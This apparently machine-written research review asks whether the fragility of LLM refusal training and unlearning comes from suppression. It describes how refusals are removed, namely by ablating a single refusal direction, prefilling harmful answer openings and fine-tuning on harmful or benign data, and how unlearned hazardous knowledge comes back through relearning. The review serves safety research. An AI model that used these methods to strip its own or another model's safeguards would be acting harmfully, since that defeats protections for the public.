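# Recoverable unlearning as a test of whether brittleness is specific to suppression

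## What is being tested, and what would each result mean?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first train it at length to give it its abilities, then train it more briefly to shape its behaviour, which includes teaching it to refuse requests for help with weapons, fraud or abuse. This safety training works fairly well in ordinary use, but after a small amount of further training, the model answers requests it used to refuse. Some researchers take this as evidence that suppressing behaviour is a poor way to align a model (to make it act as its developers intend), and that developers should teach it values or reasons that lead to good behaviour.

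Research on unlearning makes that conclusion harder to draw. Unlearning is an attempt to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so that there is nothing left to refuse, but it is also easy to undo. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that dozens of steps of hostile retraining have consistently undone the leading methods for both refusal and unlearning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) cites studies in which even harmless retraining weakened refusals, and *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) cites others in which a small amount of benign, unrelated text brought back unlearned knowledge. If removal fails in the same way as suppression, then suppression may not be why refusals are brittle. Perhaps any change made after the first stage of training would fail in this way.

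### Weights, activations and the stages of training

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes from the weights and one particular input. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Post-training is all later training that shapes how the pretrained model behaves. Much of it is fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more selective set of data. At each training step, the training program measures the model's error on a batch of examples and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it.

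Refusal training teaches a model, during post-training, to decline harmful requests. Developers show the model such requests with the refusals they want, or they reward refusals above compliant answers. *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, describes both techniques as suppression. For this question, suppression means training that penalises or blocks an output without giving the model a reason or a value that would lead it to a different one.

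Unlearning is training or editing meant to make a model lack knowledge it has already acquired. It works from two collections of text: a forget set, whose content should go, and a retain set, whose content should stay. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give enhanced pandemic pathogens as an example of material to forget and general biology as an example of material to keep. One of the simpler methods, gradient difference, trains the model to minimise

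−L(forget set) + L(retain set),

where L is the model's prediction error. The minus sign makes the model worse at the forget set while the second term keeps it good at the rest. Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works further inside. It pushes the activations for forget-set text towards a random direction and holds the activations for retain-set text close to their original values.

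Researchers often judge unlearning with WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark that measures hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. A low score means that the model no longer picks the right answers, but it may still contain the information. Researchers can check this by probing, which means training a small classifier, sometimes just a weighted sum, to recover the right answer from the model's activations. If the classifier succeeds, the information is still in the model, even if the model answers incorrectly.

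This matters more because some developers release their models' weights. *Guardrails Under Test*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, explains that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model, however, is a downloadable file that nobody can recall. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, the company reverted an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found it excessively sycophantic. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading over three million times a month. Anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune them and switch off any filter the developer placed around the model. Casper and colleagues concede that a user can undo any safeguard with enough data and fine-tuning, so the practical measure is tamper resistance, which is how much fine-tuning is needed to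 undo the safeguard.

### Brittle is an observation, shallow is an explanation

A trained effect is brittle if it disappears after a small later change, which anyone can check by making the change and retesting the model. A trained change is shallow if it leaves the underlying structure in place. Shallowness is a claim about the inside of the model, and if true, it would explain the brittleness. Writers on unlearning often move from calling an effect brittle to calling the change shallow without distinguishing the two.

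The clearest account of shallowness comes from Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. They worked mainly with small models whose abilities they had built in or could specify exactly. They fine-tuned one model, which could count how often a certain symbol appeared in a string, to count a different symbol. In some of the training strings the two counts differed by a fixed amount, so the model could get the new count by keeping the old counter and adding a constant. Fine-tuning tended to find solutions of this kind. Jain and colleagues call the added piece a "wrapper". As evidence, they showed that a simple probe could still read the old answers from the activations, and that disabling a few neurons or briefly fine-tuning on the original kind of data could bring the old ability back.

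Fast recovery alone does not show that safety training is a wrapper, even though a wrapper would explain its brittleness. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) separate how much information a model holds from how quickly it learns. They construct a model whose output representation carries no information about the target answers, so no decoder of that representation could beat guessing, yet the model learns the answers in a single training step. They also prove that two models can compute exactly the same function and hold exactly the same information, yet differ in how fast fine-tuning changes them. The one-step model is an artificial mathematical example and should not be taken as typical of unlearned models, but it shows that quick recovery does not prove the knowledge was there all along, because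 a model may lack knowledge and still be able to learn it quickly.

### The inference and the two places where it can fail

The argument that unlearning clears suppression of special blame, or at least weakens the case against it, runs as follows.

1. Refusal training is suppression, and its effects are brittle.
2. Unlearning aims at removal, which is not suppression.
3. The effects of unlearning are brittle too, to a comparable degree.
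4. Brittleness therefore occurs both with and without suppression, so the brittleness of refusals does not single out suppression as the cause.

Unlearning serves here as a control because it resembles refusal training in most respects but doesn't involve suppression. Even if every step of the argument holds, it only removes one piece of evidence against suppression and provides none in its favour. Refusal training and unlearning might be brittle for different reasons, or suppression might worsen a weakness that all late changes to a model have.

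Step 2 is the premise more open to challenge. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) proposes reserving the word "unlearning" for methods that meet a strict guarantee. Under this guarantee, a procedure unlearns a forget set F from training data D if the models it produces are approximately indistinguishable from models trained from scratch on D without F, meaning that a stated measure of the distance between the two stays below a stated tolerance. Most unlearning work on language models offers no such guarantee. *Position* sorts this work into suppressing outputs, scrambling internal representations, editing facts, training refusals and intervening while the model runs, and says that WMDP measures the suppression of a capability. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, also labels one class of methods suppression-intended.

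*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting a row from a database, because no identifiable set of weights corresponds to one document. Retraining without the document is the "gold standard", but it is often prohibitively expensive, and the new model may still infer much of the document's content from the remaining data.

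Whether unlearning is a form of suppression depends on whether "suppression" describes what a method leaves in the model or what it trains the model to do. Jang and Lee (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods on image classifiers and, for most of them, could restore the supposedly forgotten information from the middle layers. They conclude that those methods only suppress, which classifies a method by what remains in the model afterwards. That usage is reasonable, but it makes "suppression is brittle" nearly true by definition, since we discover that knowledge was only suppressed by recovering it. To make a causal claim about suppression, we have to classify methods by what they train the model to do, before we know how well they hold up.

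Unlearning methods differ in how closely they resemble suppression. Gradient difference looks very much like it, because it directly lowers the probability of the forbidden text. RMU is harder to classify, because it disrupts activations without penalising any particular answer. Developers can get a cleaner control by training a model to imitate another model that never had the knowledge, which gives it something to copy instead of something to avoid. Whether the standard methods make a fair control remains in dispute.

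The third step depends on a comparison that is hard to make, because researchers usually measure the two effects differently. They score a lost refusal by how many harmful requests the model now answers, and recovered knowledge by accuracy on a test. Fine-tuning may also have different effects in the two cases. A model can stop refusing without learning anything about the subject, while fine-tuning on the forget set can teach the missing material from scratch. Łucki and colleagues reduced these difficulties by training one version of the same model to refuse and another to unlearn, then scoring both on WMDP.

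### Three rival explanations

One explanation attributes brittleness to the suppressive objective. Penalising an output leaves whatever produced it intact and offers nothing to replace it, so a little further training brings the output back. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives this view some of its appeal. It describes fine-tuning a Claude model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI assistant passes up an opportunity to act unethically. Misconduct in similar test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts was also more likely to reason about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. This comparison measures how well training carries over to new situations, not whether the effect survives later fine-tuning, which is what brittleness concerns.

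A second explanation is that safeguards are fragile because they are added late in training. *Deep Ignorance*, a paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, attributes the fragility of current safeguards to "post hoc suppression", a phrase that combines two possible causes, the lateness and the suppression. Part of the case for lateness alone is that safety training can use far less data than the main training. The main training of EleutherAI's research models, which are small by commercial standards, used 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). Kutasov and colleagues' most efficient safety dataset had 3 million, about 1/180,000 as many. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that they resist being moved from the distribution they learned in pretraining and return to it quickly when later training pushes them back towards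 it. In the paper's experiments, training a later version of a model back towards an earlier stage gave a lower error than training the earlier version forwards.

*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) points out an odd consequence of this account. A more heavily aligned model should revert faster, because training has moved it further from its original state. The account doesn't depend on whether the late training suppresses, removes or persuades. Kutasov and colleagues also report results that lend it some support, and they suspect that where safety training leaves gaps, a model falls back on what pretraining led it to expect of an AI.

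The third explanation is inherited weights. Every post-hoc method (one applied after pretraining) starts from weights that already encode the unwanted knowledge or behaviour, and it may change the model's outputs without removing what the weights encode. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) isolated this factor in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. The first student could already predict Korean text, and training pulled those predictions towards the oracle's, while the second started with no knowledge of Korean. If one student then learned Korean faster than the other, the difference would point to their starting weights.

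Inheritance depends on more than how little the weights moved. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that the total distance between the original and the unlearned weights poorly predicts resistance. A large edit may mostly change weights that the retained abilities need, while a smaller one may change the weights that carry the knowledge.

Late timing and inherited weights are easy to confuse, since a late change normally inherits old weights. They come apart when suppression happens during pretraining. Suppose that developers leave harmful text in the corpus but penalise the model for reproducing it from the start. The suppression is then early, yet the model may still learn the content and carry it in its weights. (Filtering, in which developers delete the text before the model reads it, is a different case. It suppresses nothing and leaves nothing to inherit, so all three explanations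 predict that its effects should last.)

| Case | Prediction if the suppressive objective is at fault | Prediction if late timing is at fault | Prediction if inherited weights are at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Brittle | Brittle | Brittle |
| Unlearning | Durable, provided the method is not itself suppression | Brittle | Brittle |
| Imitation of a model that never had the knowledge, starting from the old weights | Durable | Brittle | Brittle |
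| Suppression during pretraining | Brittle | Durable | Brittle if the model learned the content anyway |
| Values taught late | Durable | Brittle | Brittle, unless the old weights already support those values |

Refusal training, the case that started the argument, cannot distinguish between the explanations because they all predict what researchers observe. Imitation is more informative than ordinary unlearning. It makes the old outputs less likely only as a by-product of copying, so if the results count against the suppressive-objective account, it is harder to defend that account by saying the method was really suppression.

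The same account can also be tested by teaching a model values late in training, rather than removing knowledge. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran such a test at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction, then fine-tuned it towards bad medical advice to see how much of the good behaviour would survive. The exception in the last cell of the table complicates any such test. Pretraining text contains many honest and considerate people, and a value that builds on what the model learned from them might last because of the old weights. Durable values would then be evidence against late timing as the cause of brittleness, but they would not show that inheriting old weights is harmless when developers want to remove knowledge.

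The table also simplifies what the experiments will show. Tamper resistance comes in degrees, and more than one explanation may be true. The informative result will therefore often be a difference in degree between two methods that differ in only one respect, for example that one withstands ten times as much fine-tuning as the other.

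## What does the removal of refusals show about refusal training?

When a model starts answering requests it used to refuse, it may have just learned the harmful answers, or it may have had them all along. Researchers can't easily tell which if the fine-tuning data contained harmful answers. They can avoid this problem by intervening on the model's activations, which teaches it nothing, or by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Both kinds of experiment indicate that refusal training leaves harmful abilities in place and adds a response that stops the model from using them.

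### One direction in activation space

For each token it reads, a model computes a list of numbers called activations, often thousands long, and updates the list layer by layer. The list represents a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a fixed pattern of changes across the list. Researchers have found directions that track features such as sentiment, the language of a text or the truth of a statement.

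Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one for refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded its activations between the end of the instruction and the start of the answer, and averaged them within each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

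Cancelling this one component almost eliminated refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. It should have made little difference if refusal depended on many unrelated features of the activations. Adding the component made models refuse harmless requests. For example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous.

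Removing the direction barely changed the models' other abilities. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on mathematics problems, down from 91.2%. The intervention used no examples of harmful answers, so the models could not have learned the harmful material from it and must have retained that material through refusal training.

The result has held up in newer models. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, and refusal of harmful requests fell from 92–99% to 2–6%. Removing a random direction changed nothing, so the drop depended on which direction was removed.

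Still, "one direction" is a simplification. In the 2024 experiments, the altered Llama-2 models still refused many requests when the developer's safety instructions stayed in the prompt. The 70-billion-parameter version complied with 4.4% of harmful requests with those instructions and 62.9% without them. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, any of which can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for eleven sets of refusals. In a Gemma model, removing any one of them had little effect on refusals as a whole, and removing even the best direction drawn from a mixture left many refusals of badly specified tasks in place.

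It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues named it for its effect, and they allow that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The direction doesn't seem to be the whole mechanism either. After Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to stop refusing, putting the original direction back into its activations raised the refusal rate to at most 37%, compared with 92% before fine-tuning.

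### The first few tokens of an answer

A second account describes refusal training by its effect on the text a model writes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(its first token) × P(the rest, given the first token).

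The probability of an answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Training can make the answer very unlikely by bringing the first probability close to zero, while the second stays as high as it was in the pretrained model. Anything that gets the model past the first token then brings the answer back. This sense of "shallow" is more specific than leaving the underlying structure in place, because it concerns positions in the answer rather than parts of the model.

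Several measurements support the view that safety training needed to supply little more than the opening of a refusal, because pretraining had already taught the model how a refusal continues. When Llama-2-7B-Chat received 330 harmful requests, 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the experimenters began its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that rate dropped to 2.1%.

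Qi and colleagues also compared chat models with their pretrained versions, token by token, on the same harmful answers. They used KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, and found large differences over the first few tokens and much smaller ones after that. Accordingly, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and in 57.0% when given the first 40. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples also had its largest effect on the opening tokens, and it raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps.

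They trace the pattern to the answers that appear in training. People who write example answers do not start giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the data contain no such answers. When developers train with rewards, the model soon refuses from the first token, so it rarely produces the later harmful tokens that the reward would penalise.

To fix this, they added the missing examples by writing answers to 256 harmful requests that began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then switched to a refusal. After further training on these "safety recovery examples", mixed with ordinary ones, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued a five-token harmful opening in 2.8% of cases and a 40-token one in 4.5%. Its general performance changed little.

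The paper also proposes a fine-tuning objective that penalises large changes to the first five tokens of an answer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers to 88.9% with the ordinary objective, but to only 4.6% with this one. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could use it. It can't protect open-weight models, because anyone who has the weights can choose a different objective.

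Later work suggests that the concentration on early tokens has little to do with refusal itself. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that two standard techniques, training on example answers and training on preferences between answers, mainly change the early tokens and leave later predictions close to those of the pretrained model. The refusal openings above make this plausible, because once an answer has begun with "I cannot", the pretrained model already predicts the rest fairly well, leaving little error for training to correct. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) likewise attributes the problem to the way language models learn from sequences, "independent of the specific alignment methodology employed".

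If that is right, developers who used the same techniques to teach a value might get an equally shallow result. But training does not always have shallow effects. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that learned to write an assessment of a conversation before making a decision. Training changed the model's predictions throughout the assessment, not just at the first few tokens, and changed them most near the decision.

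### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Even harmless training data can weaken refusals, and Qi and colleagues hypothesize that this happens because it changes how the model begins its answers. Chat models tend to open ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the answers in many datasets begin without them. Training on those answers requires large changes at the first tokens, which may also disrupt the openings of refusals. In one run on a dataset of summaries, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers reached 22.1% after ten training steps and was only slightly higher, 25.5%, after more than 600.

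When a model starts giving more harmful answers, its activations may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may distinguish them as well as before while the model refuses less. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested which happens. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models from five families, with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained a small set of added weights for 120 versions and all the weights for the other 18.

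The researchers used five datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions with answers, Code-Alpaca contains programming tasks, GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA contains medical exam questions. The researchers trained each version on 1,600 examples from one dataset, then gave it 288 harmful requests and had two other language models judge the answers. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of harmful requests answered rose by at least 10 percentage points, which happened in 84 of the 138 versions.

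How much fine-tuning weakened refusal depended heavily on the kind of data. Among the seven models in the main comparison, Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 fine-tuned versions, Dolly in 18 of 21 and Code-Alpaca in 15 of 21, with median rises in compliance of 22, 22 and 15 points. The mathematics and medical questions mostly had no such effect. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where the mathematics problems raised compliance by 23 to 35 points. After training on programming tasks, one version of Ministral-8B answered 91.7% of the harmful requests, up from 24.3% before.

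To see how fine-tuning had changed each model internally, Cao and colleagues trained probes on the original model to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied them without retraining to its fine-tuned versions. This shows whether a fine-tuned model still represents the distinction in the same form, whereas retrained probes would have shown only that the information was present somewhere.

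They took readings at the last token of the request, where the model has read the whole request, and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow, where the model computes the first token of its answer. At each position, they measured the separation between harmful and harmless requests, which is the gap between their average probe scores divided by the spread of the scores. In the table, a separation of 1 means that fine-tuning did not change it.

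| Model | Harmful requests answered before fine-tuning | Versions with weakened refusal | Harmful requests answered by those versions | Separation at end of request, all versions | Separation just before the answer, weakened versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% | 1.00–1.06 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.01–1.03 | 0.44–0.53 |
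| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% | 1.00–1.07 | 0.44–0.49 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.03–1.13 | 0.33–0.37 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.97–1.04 | 0.20–0.45 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.97–1.01 | 0.35–0.49 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% | 1.00–1.02 | 0.57–0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% | 1.00–1.04 | 0.41–0.50 |
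| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 53.5–84.4% | 0.98–1.05 | 0.23–0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B, all weights trained | 3.1% | 9 of 9 | 40.6–70.8% | 1.02–1.07 | 0.32–0.41 |

After fine-tuning, the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at the end of the request. In every version, it scored a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time. Just before the answer, the separation fell to a median of 0.38 in versions where refusal had weakened, compared with 0.87 in versions where it had not. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests had not moved. The more a version's compliance had risen, the less separation remained (a rank correlation of −0.87).

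The same relation held between individual requests. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average harmless request and 1 is its average harmful one, the requests that a weakened model answered had fallen to a median of 0.39 just before the answer. Those it still refused had fallen to 0.62. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

The change inside the model also came early. Cao and colleagues followed some runs step by step. In those that ended with weakened refusal, median separation just before the answer had dropped to 0.50 after 25 of the 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45. By then, compliance had risen by 9 points of its eventual 22-point increase.

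The refusal direction is also a difference in average activations just before the answer. Separation along this direction fell to 0.43 in versions with weakened refusal and to 0.88 in the others. Separation along the corresponding direction at the end of the request stayed at 1.01 in both groups. *Minionese* cites earlier experiments by Zhao and colleagues that also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal.

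The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so the probes may have partly detected differences in style. On requests from other collections, the probes were less accurate even in the original models. The weakened versions kept a median of 0.84 of the separation at the end of the request, against 0.46 just before the answer. The contrast between the two positions remains, but recognition may be less well preserved than the main figures suggest. A probe also shows only what information the activations carry, which the model may not use, and Cao and colleagues do not claim that the drift they measured causes the loss of refusals.

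### A response attached to existing knowledge

A model that has lost its refusals seems to still represent harmful requests as harmful, but with a weaker link from that representation to refusal. Refusal training does not appear to have created the representation. Lee and colleagues trained probes on three pretrained models that had never had safety training. The probes separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 in the safety-trained versions of the same models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Most of what survives fine-tuning was therefore present before refusal training, so its survival is not a sign that safety training has partly held.

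They also tested whether fine-tuned models could still turn recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. After fine-tuning on harmful examples had reduced refusals to nearly zero, they replaced the activations at one layer with the original model's activations for the same prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing them about halfway through the network or later restored most refusals, even though the subsequent layers kept their fine-tuned weights. The original model's activations for a harmless prompt restored almost none. The later layers could still produce a refusal given the right input, but the fine-tuned earlier layers no longer produced that input.

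This resembles the "wrapper" that Jain and colleagues found in small models, where fine-tuning added something on top of an ability without changing the ability. Refusal training attached a behaviour to the model's knowledge of how to recognise harmful requests and how to fulfil them, and left both kinds of knowledge intact. Refusal training only aims to stop the model from using its knowledge of how to fulfil harmful requests, so leaving that knowledge intact is not a failure by the method's own standard, though it would be for an unlearning method.

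None of these experiments shows that a different objective would have made refusal harder to remove. The refusal direction appeared both in models trained on example answers and in models trained on preferences, but both kinds of refusal training count as suppression. Cao and colleagues saw the same pattern in models with varied post-training, though they did not run a controlled comparison of training methods. A model with well-taught values would presumably also need some link between recognising harm and acting on that recognition, and 1,600 harmless examples might weaken that link too.

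Some evidence suggests that the durability of refusals can vary while the training objective stays the same. Qi and colleagues trained a model on safety recovery examples, which still taught it only to refuse, without reasons. After fine-tuning on a harmless dataset of database queries, it gave harmful answers 3.8% of the time, compared with 15.4% for the original model. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the figures were 55.2% and 88.9%. Part of the gain may reflect the extra safety training, and a model that gives harmful answers 55.2% of the time is hardly robust. But if one form of refusal training can outlast another, the suppressive objective alone cannot explain why ordinary refusals are fragile. To isolate the effect of the objective, researchers would have to train one copy of a pretrained model on bare refusals and another on an equal amount of data that gives reasons for refusing,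 then fine-tune both in the same way.

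## Does unlearned hazardous knowledge come back?

Unlearning must meet a stricter standard than refusal training. After unlearning, a model should be unable to answer questions about the removed knowledge, however a user words them, and fine-tuning that doesn't supply the answers should not restore its ability to answer. Few tested methods meet this standard. The rest fall short in different ways, and RMU passes some tests that the others fail.

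### What a low WMDP score means

Li and colleagues introduced WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, in 2024, together with RMU. Its questions test knowledge related to dangerous abilities as a proxy for the abilities themselves. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing scores about 25%. The cybersecurity part alone has 1,987 questions, so a model that guesses on all of them would usually score within two percentage points of 25%.

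Successful unlearning should lower the score to about 25% and no further. To score far lower, a model would have to distinguish right answers from wrong ones and select the wrong ones.

Even a score near 25% may not mean the model has lost the knowledge. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues point out in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) that an unlearning method can pass a multiple-choice test by disturbing how the model ranks a few candidate tokens at a single position. This may not change what the model can write in its own words.

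### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) sorts twelve unlearning methods into three families: those that drive the model's outputs away from the forget set, those that disrupt its internal representations, and those that train it to reject questions about the forbidden subject. Rejection-based methods closely resemble refusal training, so they would make a poor control for it. Most of the experiments below concern the other two families.

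Gradient ascent is gradient difference without the retain-set term. It raises prediction error, which has no upper limit, so the process has no natural end, and too much of it damages the model's other abilities.

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, also lowers the probability of forget-set answers, but it measures progress against the original model. If p is the probability that the model now gives an answer and p₀ is the probability that the original gave it, NPO minimises

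(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β),

where β is a positive constant. Once p is far below p₀, this quantity hardly changes, so the pressure on the model fades and training is more stable than gradient ascent. SimNPO is a simplified variant. All of these objectives count as suppression, since none gives the model anything to write instead.

RMU works at one layer, part of the way through the network:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, chooses a layer, and draws a random direction u, which stays fixed throughout.
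2. The model being trained reads some forget-set text. The first loss measures how far its activations at the chosen layer are from the random target.
3. Both models read some retain-set text. The second loss measures how far apart their activations are.
4. The training program adjusts weights at or just below the chosen layer to reduce the sum of the losses, then repeats the process with new text.

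In symbols, the losses are

L_forget = average over forget-set tokens t of ‖h(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over retain-set tokens t of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

L = L_forget + α·L_retain.

Here h(t) is the list of activations the model being trained computes at token t, and h₀(t) is the frozen copy's list for the same token. The vector u has length 1, and the constant c sets the size of the target. Double bars denote the length of a vector, so each loss is an average squared distance. The constant α sets the retain set's weight.

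If this works, hazardous text produces much the same meaningless pattern at every token, so the later layers get no usable input. The standard version doesn't change the weights of those later layers, so any facts stored there remain, but the layers no longer receive the input that would normally retrieve them.

### Recovery from loosely related text

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned unlearned models on text related to the forgotten material that did not contain the answers they later tested. They call this benign relearning and tried it on three benchmarks.

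For WMDP, they unlearned biological and cybersecurity material from two models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B. They then picked 15 questions that the models could no longer answer, found public articles on related subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge from them. To test the result, they took 70 WMDP questions, removed the four options, let the models write their own answers, and had GPT-4 score those answers from 1 to 10. One model averaged 1.27 after gradient ascent and 6.2 after relearning. In another set of runs, they unlearned Zephyr-7B by training only a small set of added weights:

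| Method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 5.92 | 1.67 | 5.20 |
| Gradient difference | 5.92 | 1.09 | 5.20 |
| NPO | 5.92 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

These scores probably overstate how much knowledge returned. GPT-4 graded the quality of written answers, and unlearning can leave a model barely able to write about the subject. In the example Hu and colleagues print, the unlearned model produced a string of broken words. Fine-tuning on fluent paragraphs about biology would repair the prose even if it recovered no facts, and that alone might raise the scores by a few points.

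Their other two benchmarks avoid this problem because the model has to produce a particular name. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 authors whom researchers invented so that a model could know about them only from the benchmark. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on TOFU, used gradient ascent to unlearn ten of the authors, and selected one book by each. They then fine-tuned the model on questions that never mentioned the selected books and checked whether it could name them. When asked for books by one author before this fine-tuning, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law", a title that does not appear in the data. After relearning, it gave the correct title.

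In the third benchmark, Who's Harry Potter, the unlearning method trains the model on text from the novels with the original wording replaced by alternatives. Hu and colleagues removed every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger" from the relearning text, and the model still recovered her name. On both this benchmark and TOFU, they recovered the missing words in more than 70% of attempts when the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder, and more relearning did not always help. On TOFU, the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

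A further experiment suggests why training on text without the answer can bring the answer back. Most unlearning objectives lower the probability of each token separately, given the tokens before it, and may do little to weaken the associations between tokens. To test this, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names, including some lists that repeated "Anthony Mark". They applied unlearning to those lists until the model never produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on passages that stopped at "Anthony". The model became more likely to write "Mark" next, although "Mark" did not appear in the new data.

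Relearning restored the pair much more often when the original lists had repeated it more. After 17 steps, the pair returned in every test if it had appeared seven times, in 97% of tests if it had appeared five times, in 23% if three times, and in none if once. If hazardous knowledge behaves the same way, facts repeated in the pretraining corpus would be the easiest to recover, and a detail that appeared once might be gone. This is a guess from a toy experiment, but it would explain why a single model can seem both to forget and to remember.

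### Shared subject or shared sentence structure?

On the unlearning benchmark BLUR, models recovered more forgotten knowledge when the relearning text was more relevant to it. BLUR divides relearning texts into three levels of relevance. For Harry Potter trivia, these are descriptions of Harry himself, general material on wizards, and meaningless Latin filler. The results supported the natural assumption that recovery depends on the subject the text shares with the forgotten material.

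In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two problems with that comparison. The relevant texts were longer, so a fixed number of passes over them gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so measuring it at one fixed point can miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and recorded the best result, most of relevant text's advantage disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, the Latin filler restored about as much as the descriptions of Harry.

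They suspected that sentence structure mattered more, and used TOFU to separate it from subject. They unlearned ten authors from a Llama-2 model and tested whether it could still give their full names. One relearning set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording as the test, but about different authors. They measured the resemblance between two sentences s₁ and s₂ as

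similarity = 1 − d(s₁, s₂) / (length of the longer sentence),

where d is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one sentence into the other. By this measure, the questions about other authors averaged 0.45 in similarity to the test questions, and those about the same authors averaged 0.23.

Questions about other authors restored more names than questions about the forgotten authors under all three unlearning methods: gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the forgotten authors recovered nothing, even with prolonged fine-tuning, while questions about other authors brought names back after a few updates. SCRUB removed the names sooner than the other methods, and relearning restored them completely.

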